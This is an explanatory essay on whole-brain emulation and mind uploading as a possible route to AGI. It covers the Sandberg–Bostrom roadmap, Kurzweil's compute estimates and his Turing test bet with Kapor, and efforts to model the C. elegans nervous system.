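# Whole-brain emulation and mind uploading as a route to artificial general intelligence

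## What it means to copy a brain into a computer

Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to scan a brain in enough detail to rebuild it as a computer program that behaves as the brain does because the same causes operate inside it. Mind uploading would do this with a particular person's brain to reproduce that person's mind, and the running program would be called an upload. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but neuroscientists have built rough models that cover all the neurons of a worm, a larval fish and a fruit fly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Many of them want a brain on which they can run any experiment they like, and clinicians would welcome a test bed for treatments. Others see emulation as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine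 that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that receives, combines and passes on electrical signals. Signals arrive mostly on a branching tree of fibres, the dendrites, and leave along a single longer fibre, the axon. At rest, the voltage inside the cell is about 70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) lower than outside. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it rises past a threshold, pores in the cell's membrane called ion channels open and close in quick succession, and the voltage shoots up and drops back within a few thousandths of a second. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon.

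At the end of the axon, the signal usually crosses a synapse, the junction through which one neuron affects another. The spike triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that raises the next neuron's voltage at some synapses and lowers it at others. Synapses vary in strength, and their strengths change with experience. These changes are a large part of plasticity, the process through which a brain learns. Other chemicals, such as dopamine, alter how whole groups of neurons respond, which is called neuromodulation.

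A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. Making one gets much harder as the number of neurons grows. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, a fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion. A single mammalian neuron forms thousands of synapses.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run programs written for another by reproducing the older machine's processor and memory in software. It leaves out the electronics, which make no difference to the programs. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, carried the idea over to brains and gave it a formal definition. Suppose a system has a state x that changes at each moment according to a rule f, given an input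 I, and produces an output O according to a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state and its own rules F and G, simulates the first if the same inputs yield the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same as the first system's rule f once the states have been relabelled one for one, so that both systems reach their outputs by the same internal steps.

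Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding for a brain model. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the model and the original grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the original might equally have done.

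Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a thought experiment about a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The model cannot do this because a great many different brains could have produced the same diary, so the text cannot determine what else was in the writer's brain. In practice, a judge who asked only about subjects the diary covers might get identical answers from the model and the emulation, and so be unable to tell them apart.

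People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, calls large language models successful "brain simulation models" in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, but in *Building Brains on a Computer* he says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's as an aeroplane's differs from a bird's. In both, he says they are not emulations.

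### Recording, mapping and modelling

Building an emulation takes three kinds of work, and none can stand in for the others.

Researchers record activity in the living brain by inserting electrodes, or by engineering neurons to produce proteins that glow when the cells are active and watching them through a microscope. The recordings show how often neurons fire, in what patterns and in response to what. A wiring map cannot supply this information. Sandberg and Bostrom point to "silent" synapses, which lack a receptor they need to pass signals on in the ordinary way but look the same as working ones under an electron microscope. Researchers can also test a finished model against recordings. But recordings alone cannot show whether two neurons fire together because one drives the other or because something else drives both. To tell these cases apart, researchers use optogenetics, which makes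 chosen neurons sensitive to light so that an experimenter can switch them on or off and see what follows.

Mapping requires dead tissue, which technicians fix chemically and cut into slices some tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick. They image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting map, called the connectome, lets researchers rule out the vast majority of models that might otherwise fit the recordings. Electron microscopy shows little of the chemistry that helps determine how strongly a synapse acts, such as which neurotransmitter a cell releases or which ion channels it carries. The procedure also destroys the brain, so any recordings from that individual must be made first. Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets that combine structure and activity from the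 same animal as exceptionally rare.

Modelling means turning the data into equations and running them. The equations contain parameters, such as the strength of a synapse or how quickly a neuron recovers after firing, which modellers adjust until the model's activity matches the recordings. They can find out whether the data were good enough only by running the fitted model. They can compare its activity with recordings they didn't use to fit it, or give it a simulated or robotic body (embodiment) and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

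A close match between a model and a recording of neural activity is only limited evidence that the model works the way the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom cite fitting experiments in which quite different combinations of ion-channel properties produced the same neural activity. A model can therefore reproduce a recording with the wrong mechanism, which makes it a simulation in the sense defined above, even if its parts are biologically realistic. Experiments that disturb the brain and the model in the same way are a harder test, because two mechanisms that behave alike when undisturbed may respond differently when disturbed.

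### From a single equation to a branching cell

How much of a neuron has to go into the model? One of the simplest answers in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It treats the membrane as a store of electric charge with a leak: input current fills the store, and the charge drains away when the input stops. The equation for the voltage u is

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I

Here u_rest is the resting voltage, I is the input current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ (tau) sets how quickly the voltage responds. When u reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and sets u to a reset value.

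A model neuron might have a resting and reset voltage of −70 millivolts, a threshold of −50 millivolts, a τ of 20 milliseconds and a resistance of 100 megohms. An input of 0.15 nanoamperes gives R·I = 15 millivolts, so the voltage rises towards −55 millivolts and the neuron never fires. At 0.3 nanoamperes, R·I is 30 millivolts, and the voltage rises towards −40 millivolts. It crosses the threshold after 20 × ln 3, or about 22 milliseconds, then resets and starts again, giving about 45 spikes a second. Doubling the current to 0.6 nanoamperes shortens the interval to about 8 milliseconds and raises the rate to about 123 spikes a second. So even this simple model doesn't fire when the input is weak, and above the threshold its firing rate isn't proportional to the input.

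Simulating an integrate-and-fire neuron takes only about 5 arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time, according to estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom take from the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which computes the flow of ions through separate channels, requires about 1,200. Izhikevich's own model requires 13 and reproduces more of the firing patterns seen in real neurons than either, but its variables do not correspond to particular physical parts of the cell.

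All of these models are point neurons when they use one voltage for the whole cell. In a real neuron, the voltage differs from place to place. A signal fades as it travels along a dendrite, and separate branches can carry out their own computations before anything reaches the cell body. A compartment model therefore divides the neuron into segments short enough that the voltage hardly varies within each one. Every segment has its own equation, which includes a term for current flowing in from its neighbours. Unlike a point neuron, which simply adds up its inputs, a compartment model can distinguish two inputs that arrive together on one branch from two that arrive on different branches.

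A simulated neuron takes more computation the more compartments it is divided into. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a finely divided neuron takes a thousand to ten thousand times as much computation as a single-compartment one, and that a human brain modelled down to its synapses would need about 10¹⁵ compartments. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments per neuron may be enough in many situations, but nobody has established whether that holds for a whole brain.

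Modellers of small brains have had enough computing power but have lacked the data to set their models' parameters. Schons calculates that a 1980s computer chip could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times the number in a worm.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in 2007, and its central claim is that one can copy a brain without understanding thought. On their account an emulation needs a database of the brain's parts and connections, together with the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If some rhythm across the cortex turns out to matter for perception, a correct model of the neurons will produce that rhythm whether or not the programmers have ever heard of it. It is even possible, they write, to know every component and interaction while having no idea how these give rise to intelligence or consciousness.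 (The inventor Ray Kurzweil favours the opposite route, which is to learn the brain's principles and engineer with them.)

They acknowledge that copying a brain still requires some understanding of it. Researchers have to know which facts about a synapse matter before deciding what to scan, and something about behaviour before judging whether the model works. This requires much more knowledge of cells than of minds.

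Whole-brain emulation also depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that at some level of detail, the processes below can be summarised without changing the behaviour above. Computers have this property, since one can predict a program's output without tracking individual electrons. Turbulent fluids do not, and Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if brains resemble them in this respect. They list eleven levels of detail at which a modeller might try to make this separation.

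| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information and how the mind processes it, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Functional areas and the links between them |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Spikes and the changing states of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages, as in compartment models |
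| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7. Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8. States of protein complexes | Also how proteins fit together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where these sit inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | Also the position and random motion of each molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

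Each level further down the table requires more computing power and less theory. A model at level 1 requires a worked-out account of thinking, which the roadmap's approach is meant to make unnecessary. In an informal poll, most of the invited experts at the workshop expected an emulation to need a level of detail between 4 and 6, although two thought that early attempts might have to go as deep as level 8 or 9. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail as an open question, to be answered by experiments on small animals.

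The two documents differ on the role of recording from the living brain. The main capabilities in the roadmap are scanning, translating the scan into a model, and running it. Recording has no separate step because Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that researchers would learn to deduce what a neuron does from how it looks, and they made demonstrating this one of their milestones. Zanichelli and colleagues report that inferring function from structure remains unsolved, and they put recording alongside mapping and modelling. This matters greatly for uploading because a method that needs only a scan could work on a preserved brain, while one that needs extensive recordings has to begin during the person's life.

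### What counts as a whole-brain emulation

If the right level of detail is unknown, some convention has to decide which models deserve the name. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a "minimal brain emulation", and the report's companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists its requirements. The model must

- include approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- take its wiring from an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
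- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use point neurons or something more detailed;
- run at the timescale of spikes.

The requirement about cell types is there because a wiring diagram doesn't show how each neuron behaves. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* explains that each neuron's particular set of ion channels makes its behaviour in principle unique. Nobody could measure 86 billion cells one at a time, so modellers hope that neurons fall into types whose members are alike enough to share a description.

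The report's September 2025 text defines a recording as whole-brain if it captures more than 90 percent of neurons at once. The website and the launch announcement set a stricter threshold of 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. No laboratory has met either threshold at single-neuron resolution in any animal. The closest recording, in larval zebrafish, reached about 80 percent.

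These criteria cover only what a model contains, so a model could satisfy all five and still behave little like the animal. Zanichelli and colleagues treat how well a model works as a separate matter of measurement. Schons requires more of what he calls a biologically faithful emulation: multi-compartment neurons, non-neural cells, interacting systems of neuromodulation, a virtual body, and connections that grow and disappear as they do in life. Plasticity is particularly hard to leave out of a model of a person. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that an emulation whose synapses never changed would probably resemble a severely confused patient who can't form new lasting memories.

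### Emulation, general intelligence and the person scanned

Whether an emulation would be an AGI depends on the definition of AGI, and there is no agreed test. Some definitions require the abilities of an ordinary adult, others require outperforming people in most paid work, and they differ on whether physical tasks count. A faithful emulation of a worm would not meet any of these definitions, but one of a human adult would meet the ordinary-adult standard almost by definition. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats a program that behaves "truly as a human" as an AGI "in a sense". However, an emulated accountant would have an accountant's skills, so a definition that requires expert work across most fields would call for many emulations of different people, or for one that had time to learn much more.

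Even if a brain emulation would be an AGI, it would not follow that AGI requires emulation. Birds show that flight is possible, but aircraft designers achieved it without copying feathers. The evidence on whether AGI requires emulation comes from AI systems built on other principles and how capable they are.

Neither answer settles what would become of a person who was scanned. Sandberg and Bostrom rank possible successes from a bare list of parts up to an emulation recognisable as one individual's brain. Above these they place filling a human social role, having conscious experience, and being the same person as the original. They don't examine these last three, which they consider poorly understood and hard to test. Functionalism would lead us to expect an upload to be conscious, since it holds that a mind depends on how its parts are causally organised, whatever they are made of. Whether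 the upload is the same person is a separate question of numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing rather than exactly alike. An upload might match the original in every memory and habit that anyone could check, but an operator could start two such uploads from the same scan.

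## Kurzweil's argument that the Turing test does not require uploading

Ray Kurzweil expects machines to match human intelligence, without copying anyone's mind, years before people upload their minds. In a July 2006 lecture in Vermont, published as *How Neuronanotechnology Will Lead to Melding of Mind and Machine* (Kurzweil, 2007), he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and uploading in the 2040s.

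Kurzweil uses the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, to judge whether an AI has reached human level. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and with people, all of whom try to seem human, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably identify it. Turing wanted to replace the vague question of whether machines can think with one that an experiment could settle. His paper also answered nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine, but according to The New Atlantis, people remember the paper for the game.

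### Any convincing mind or one particular mind

A machine can pass the Turing test with any mind that a judge would accept as human, whereas an upload has to reproduce a particular person. Human minds vary enormously. Kurzweil's example is musical ability, which ranges from that of a man whistling to that of Mozart. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he proposes a separate test for uploads, which an upload of Jane Smith would pass if a judge could not tell it from Jane Smith herself. A machine with an invented life story might pass the Turing test but fail this one because it could not answer questions about her sister.

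The judges in Turing's test see only typed answers, so passing cannot depend on any particular mechanism for producing them. An upload of an ordinary adult should pass, and so should any other program that converses equally well. To that extent, Kurzweil's conclusion that the test does not require uploading follows from how Turing set it up.

Uploading is a more exacting task than passing the Turing test, but that does not by itself show that it will happen later, because a more exacting task can still be easier. Someone who knows no Finnish can photocopy a page of a Finnish novel but cannot write a convincing page of Finnish. If engineers could similarly copy a brain without understanding how it works, uploading might arrive before anyone understood intelligence well enough to program it.

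Kurzweil therefore needs the further premise that engineers cannot copy a brain without first learning the basic principles of human intelligence. On this view, AI would come first, because engineers could build an intelligent machine as soon as they knew those principles, while an upload would also require all the details of one individual.

### Two estimates of computing power

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimates that reproducing what the brain's regions do would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that capturing an individual would take 10¹⁹.

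He reaches the lower figure by taking a few regions that researchers had already modelled and scaling up:

- The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the image-processing part of the retina detects edges and motion ten million times a second. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10⁹ a second in all. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this piece of retina, which gives roughly 10¹⁴.
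- Lloyd Watts, who models the auditory system, needed about 10¹¹ calculations per second to locate sounds as well as people do. The regions that do this contain at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10¹⁴.
- A University of Texas model of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, used 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons that makes 10¹⁵.

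Kurzweil then raises the figure to 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

Kurzweil bases his higher estimate on the number of connections between neurons. He assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Each connection can act about 200 times a second, which makes roughly 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second. He allows 1,000 calculations per event to capture the complicated interactions in the dendrites and elsewhere in the neuron, which gives 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

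| | Reproducing what regions do | Capturing an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁹ |
| Memory | 10¹³ bits | 10¹⁸ bits |
| Basis of the memory figure | 10⁷ items of knowledge at 10⁶ bits each | 10¹⁴ connections at 10⁴ bits each |
| When $1,000 buys the computing power | About 2020 | Early 2030s |
| When the goal is reached | 2029 | End of the 2030s (book), 2040s (lecture) |

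The thousandfold gap in computation comes from the level of detail. A programmer who knows what a region does can ignore what happens inside each neuron and use any efficient method that gives the same results. Preserving one person's memories doesn't allow this, because they depend on the state of particular connections. The gap in computer memory is larger, at a factor of 100,000. Kurzweil expects that a real upload would mix the two approaches, using standard modules for tasks such as basic sensory processing and fine detail only where personality and skills reside.

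In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the lower figure is for a simulation and the higher one is for something much closer to an emulation. Kurzweil defends simulation by comparing the brain to the pancreas. A device that measures glucose and releases insulin can replace part of the organ's work without modelling its cells, and Kurzweil argues that brain regions are also simpler to describe than the neurons in them. But physicians knew what the pancreas does with glucose before anyone built a substitute, and researchers have yet to work out what much of the cortex does.

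The estimate of 10¹⁶ also depends on regions that were unusually well understood. Scaling up from the retina by weight assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram, and the sound-location estimate relies on a similar assumption per neuron. The three results agree to within a factor of ten, but they would agree even if the regions for language and planning worked quite differently.

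Kurzweil answers that exponential growth soon makes up for such errors. He calculates that if he had underestimated the brain's computing capacity a thousandfold, his larger forecasts would slip by only about eight years. Computing prices have fallen more slowly than this requires. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil estimates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. He had credited a personal computer of that time with a little over 10⁹ calculations per second, so the same money would now buy roughly 10¹³, far short of the 10¹⁶ he had projected for 2025. The shortfall mattered less to AI than he might have feared, because AI laboratories spend much more than $1,000 on hardware.

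### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap proposes blind copying, which Kurzweil grants is possible in theory but calls "very unrealistic". Copying a brain atom by atom isn't feasible, so someone has to decide which features to keep. In the book he asks whether a scan must record each neurotransmitter's overall level, its position, or the shape of its molecules. He cites research suggesting that memory depends on the arrangement and shape of certain proteins in the synapse. If that is right, a scan of the wiring alone would lose the memories, and a scan that kept them would need the detail found around levels 7 and 8 of the roadmap's eleven levels.

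Sandberg and Bostrom accept that somebody must choose which details to model, but they expect that choice to depend more on knowledge of cells than of minds. Kurzweil concludes that uploading requires understanding the principles of human intelligence, yet his examples all concern molecules and cells. Biologists could settle many such questions without a theory of thought. For instance, they could leave some detail out of a model of a small animal and check whether the model still behaved like the animal.

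Kurzweil goes further in the book, writing that nobody will be able to confirm which details are crucial until a functional simulation of human intelligence has passed the Turing test. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a program may pass by methods quite unlike the brain's. Its success would help determine what a scan of a synapse must record only if its builders had designed it as a working model of the brain.

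However, the roadmap's alternative is still only a plan, and nobody has yet reduced a model of an animal's brain to the details that matter and shown that the rest can be left out. If a copy of a brain malfunctioned, a team might also struggle to find the fault without knowing what the faulty region was supposed to do. Kurzweil is probably right that understanding the brain and copying it would advance together, but this is a weaker claim than saying that one must come before the other.

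### Where the software would come from

Kurzweil thinks that AI doesn't need uploading and that brain research will supply much of the software for AI. These two beliefs are easy to confuse, but someone could accept the first and reject the second.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, quotes Kurzweil as calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and assigning the rest to reverse-engineering the brain, or working out how it operates by studying its parts. In the lecture he predicted that by 2029 researchers would have simulations of all the brain's regions, and that general AI work and reverse engineering would together produce a machine able to pass the Turing test. He based this on his claim that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling every year, and that working models followed soon after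 the data.

AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil's argument shows at most that the software will improve quickly in some sense. Kurzweil never measures the software's progress in years or compares it with the hardware's, so the reader cannot tell whether the software would be ready in time. AI Impacts names Allen among the critics who dispute how fast understanding grows. Understanding can also grow more slowly than data, since a laboratory may double its collection of images without learning twice as much from them.

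One of the best examples in Kurzweil's lecture was a system Google had shown him that translated between English and Arabic. It had worked out its own rules from a large body of translated text, although nobody on the team spoke Arabic, and he reported that it did as well as professional translators. The team had not studied bilingual brains to build it, but Kurzweil saw no conflict in this, because the system worked by recognising patterns and he regards pattern recognition as the core of human intelligence.

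His 2024 book similarly describes deep learning, in which programmers train many layers of simple artificial units on data, as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles most conscious thought. But deep learning resembles the brain much less closely than the region-by-region simulations he had forecast. This weakens his account of where the software would come from, and therefore his reason for thinking that AI would show engineers how to upload a person. If anything, it supports his claim that AI does not require uploading, since AI would then need neither a copied brain nor a finished science of the brain.

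### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, staked $20,000 on whether any machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, Kurzweil's predicted date (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

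Turing had left open how long the interviews should last and how expert the judges should be. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the terms on which the two men settled. Each of them names one member of a committee, and those two choose a third. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Every judge then interviews the machine and each foil for two hours by text message, so a single trial takes 24 hours of conversation. The machine and the foils may all make up their life stories. To pass, the machine must meet two conditions:

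- At least two of the three judges declare it human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

The second condition is hard to meet. If the judges could not tell the machine from the people and so ranked the four at random, the machine would have a 9 in 16 (about 56 percent) chance of meeting it. Even a perfect imitation would therefore often fail a single trial. Kurzweil considers these rules much harder to satisfy than those of other versions of the test.

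Under the bet's rules, a contestant may use any form of nonbiological intelligence, explicitly including emulated neurons. An upload could therefore win the bet for Kurzweil, though he doesn't expect to need one. Judges and foils must be people without machine assistance, implanted or external.

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argues that a judge could identify a machine because it has not lived as a person. People have bodies and senses, their emotions shape what they can think, and they reflect on themselves. A clever judge would ask about these things. Kapor could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since both depend on recalling facts, but he could hardly imagine one talking convincingly about what it is like to be a person.

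He also asks where the machine would get its knowledge. Kurzweil planned to have it read scanned books, but people learn mainly from experience, and much of what they learn is tacit, meaning that they cannot put it into words. Knowledge that nobody has written down is not in any library. Kapor doubts, too, that the brain is a computer at all. He notes that scientists once likened the brain to a telephone switchboard and the heart to a pump, and expects the computer comparison to go the way of such metaphors. (The heart is an awkward example for him, because it really is a pump.)

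Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, replies that machines will have bodies, real or virtual, and that emotion will be the main target of brain research. He says hormones add little to the difficulty because the system that releases them is far simpler than the brain and carries much less information. On consciousness, he says a machine would need to reason about itself and its relations with others, which the test covers because it is a matter of performance. He treats whether the machine would have any inner experience as a separate question, which the test doesn't address.

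Kurzweil finds Kapor's point about experience the most compelling. He answers that machines will learn by dealing with people directly and by watching people deal with one another online. He also concedes that a machine would have to invent a human past, which is harder to defend under questioning than a real one. He infers that a machine would need to be more intelligent than a person to pass for one.

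Kurzweil and Kapor disagree about how much of human experience a typed conversation can reveal. People may well have as much tacit knowledge as Kapor supposes, but his argument also requires that this knowledge affect what they type in ways that a machine couldn't learn from other people's writing. People blind from birth talk sensibly about colours that they know only from others' descriptions, though they have the rest of a human life to draw on. Large language models are a much harder test of Kapor's premise because they learn mostly from text, and judges have often mistaken them for people in short conversations.

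### What passing would prove

A claim that a machine has passed the Turing test means little unless the test's terms are as detailed as those of the bet. In June 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman drew worldwide attention for supposedly passing, and people wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on his victory. Kurzweil (2014) declined the victory and published his own conversation with the chatbot to show its failings. He expected a long series of doubtful claims before a machine really passed, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

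Critics' deeper complaint is that judges see only answers and so cannot distinguish understanding from a clever trick. A long interview rules out the crudest trick, a stock of prepared replies. If each turn allowed only 20 plausible remarks, ten turns would allow about 10¹³ different conversations, far too many for anyone to script. But a two-hour interview does not rule out a machine that works out its replies in a very unhuman way. That is a serious defect if the aim is to learn how a machine thinks or whether it feels anything, but it matters less if the aim is to learn what the machine can do.

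A machine can fail the Turing test by being too capable. If it solved any mathematical problem at once, the judges would know it was a machine, so, as Kurzweil observes, a machine that passes will have had to hide much of what it can do. The human contestants need not be experts, so a machine could match them in conversation and still be unable to do the work of a surgeon or an engineer. Passing is therefore evidence of a broad command of language and common sense, but it does not establish AGI under any definition that includes expert work.

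### The dates since 2005

*The Singularity is Nearer* repeats Kurzweil's predictions that machines will pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the Singularity, when people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold, will come in 2045. Expert opinion has moved a long way towards his view. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts predicted human-level machine intelligence by around 2060. By May 2022, the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched his 2029 date, and it later moved to as early as 2026, which he notes made his forecast a relatively late one.

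Kurzweil stood by both years when Science Friday asked him about the new book, but said that a machine would probably pass the test before 2029. At a conference in Barcelona in March 2025, he called 2045 "a conservative estimate", according to a transcript in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025). TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as doubting that anyone would be convinced of AGI in 2026 and suggesting that 2027 or 2028 was possible. In November 2026 he told Fortune that people had already put language and purpose into a machine, but he gave no new dates (*Will AI ever attain consciousness?*, 2026).

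Kurzweil's date for uploading is less settled. In the 2005 book he called the end of the 2030s a conservative projection, but in the lecture a year later he gave the 2040s. Both dates depend on nanobots, microscopic robots that would scan the brain from inside. In the book, he expected the technology for them by the late 2020s. His recent talks focus more on connecting living brains to computers, which he expects in the 2030s.

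Kurzweil has kept the date 2029 but raised the standard he expects machines to meet by then. In 1999 and 2005, he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029. By October 2024, in another transcript in *Ray Kurzweil*, he was using "human-level" to mean at least as good as any human at anything a human can do. PC Gamer quotes a slightly softer version, in which machines match the most skilled people "in most respects" by 2029 but need a few more years for such things as Oscar-winning screenplays. According to a Lifeboat Foundation summary, he calls the Turing test an inadequate measure of AGI, which he now defines as expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine them.

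## The roundworm: a complete wiring diagram without a faithful emulation

Biologists published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nobody has built a faithful emulation of the animal. It ought to be the easiest candidate, because it is transparent, is about a millimetre long and has only 302 neurons. Each neuron has a name and a counterpart in every other worm, so researchers can pool measurements from many animals. As Schons acknowledges, critics ask how anyone can hope to emulate something bigger when there is still no convincing digital worm.

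The diagram took about 15 years to make. John White and his colleagues photographed thin slices of worm under an electron microscope and traced the neurons by hand in colour. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let current pass directly between cells. Their map combined parts of five animals and left a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly, which *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) addressed with new images. Laboratories have since mapped about ten worms and found that even genetically identical animals are wired differently. The 2009 paper reported that connections were more than 75 percent reproducible, but Zanichelli and colleagues cite later comparisons in which as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections differed between worms.

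### What the diagram leaves out

A wiring diagram might show ten synapses from one neuron to another without showing whether they excite or inhibit the second neuron, or how strongly. Researchers usually use genes to infer whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory, by checking which neurotransmitter the first cell makes and which receptors the second one carries. This inference can be wrong, as with the neuron AFD and its partner AIY. The pair has the molecular machinery for inhibition, but in *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) found that AFD excites AIY.

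The diagram also doesn't show how each neuron responds to its input. Most of the worm's neurons probably don't fire spikes. Their voltage rises and falls gradually, so a model neuron that fires at a threshold describes them badly. To measure a cell's electrical properties directly, an experimenter has to cut through the worm's tough outer layer and attach an electrode to one neuron, or at most a few. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) quotes two neuroscientists who considered it impossible to "simply go from the wiring diagram to the dynamics of even two neurons".

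Some signals bypass the wiring. Neuropeptides are small protein-like molecules that can drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with a matching receptor. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them, and biochemists have identified 461 matching pairs. Taylor, Santpere and colleagues (2021) found in *Molecular topography of an entire nervous system* that each type of neuron expresses its own combination of neuropeptide and receptor genes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet includes this signalling.

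Finally, worms learn to prefer smells they have encountered with food and to avoid those they have encountered with harm. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* points out that a model with a fixed connectome cannot do this.

### Models that crawl

In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that responded to pokes on the head. The team didn't know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so it used machine learning to find values that made the model respond correctly. Later modellers have often filled gaps in the same way, so it is unclear whether their models work the way the worm does.

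OpenWorm, an open-source collaboration that began in 2011, tried to simulate the whole animal from its parts. Its stated aim was to understand how behaviour emerges from the worm's physiology (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014, *OpenWorm*). One program, c302, models the neurons, and another, Sibernetic, models a soft body moving through fluid. The project had no measurements from the worm for many ion channels, so it used values from related channels in other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals ran only from the neurons to the body, so the model's neurons received no feedback about its movement.

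OpenWorm's roadmap lists a run covering 15 milliseconds of movement as the first simulation of the whole nervous system. The run produces voltages for all 302 neurons and a bending body made of about 100,000 particles. OpenWorm's design document *DD002* (February 2026) sets the next standard, a test of behaviour only, in which the model's movement should come within 15 percent of laboratory measurements of real worms.

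In BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team led by Lei Ma published in December 2024, the body also affects the brain. The model worm senses a food gradient, its neurons drive 96 muscles, and its movement changes what it senses next. It zigzags towards the food. Each neuron is a compartment model with segments less than 2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long, and the model uses 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five neurons against electrode recordings and set the others' parameters by grouping neurons with similar functions.

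The team then adjusted the strengths of the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. For each pair of neurons, it measured how closely their activity rose and fell together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The model's values differed from the real ones with a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28. The model crawled badly when the team removed the synapses or gap junctions, which shows that it depends on these connections, but the team had chosen their strengths to produce the right activity.

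*Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, from the National Biomedical Imaging Center, describes BAAIWorm as simulating all 302 of the worm's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues count 136, which falls well short of a whole-brain model, and list the rest as future work. BAAIWorm also doesn't learn, and it doesn't represent any individual worm because its data come from many animals.

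Other models cover more of the wiring or more of the behaviour. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, a thesis, joins the complete connectome to a body that sends feedback about its posture. The model crawls forwards and backwards, and turns or backs away when its neurons are stimulated at the right moments. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts a worm's movements from recordings of its neurons, and can also infer neural activity from the body's shape. It uses a simplified, statistical model of the neurons because each experiment records only some of them.

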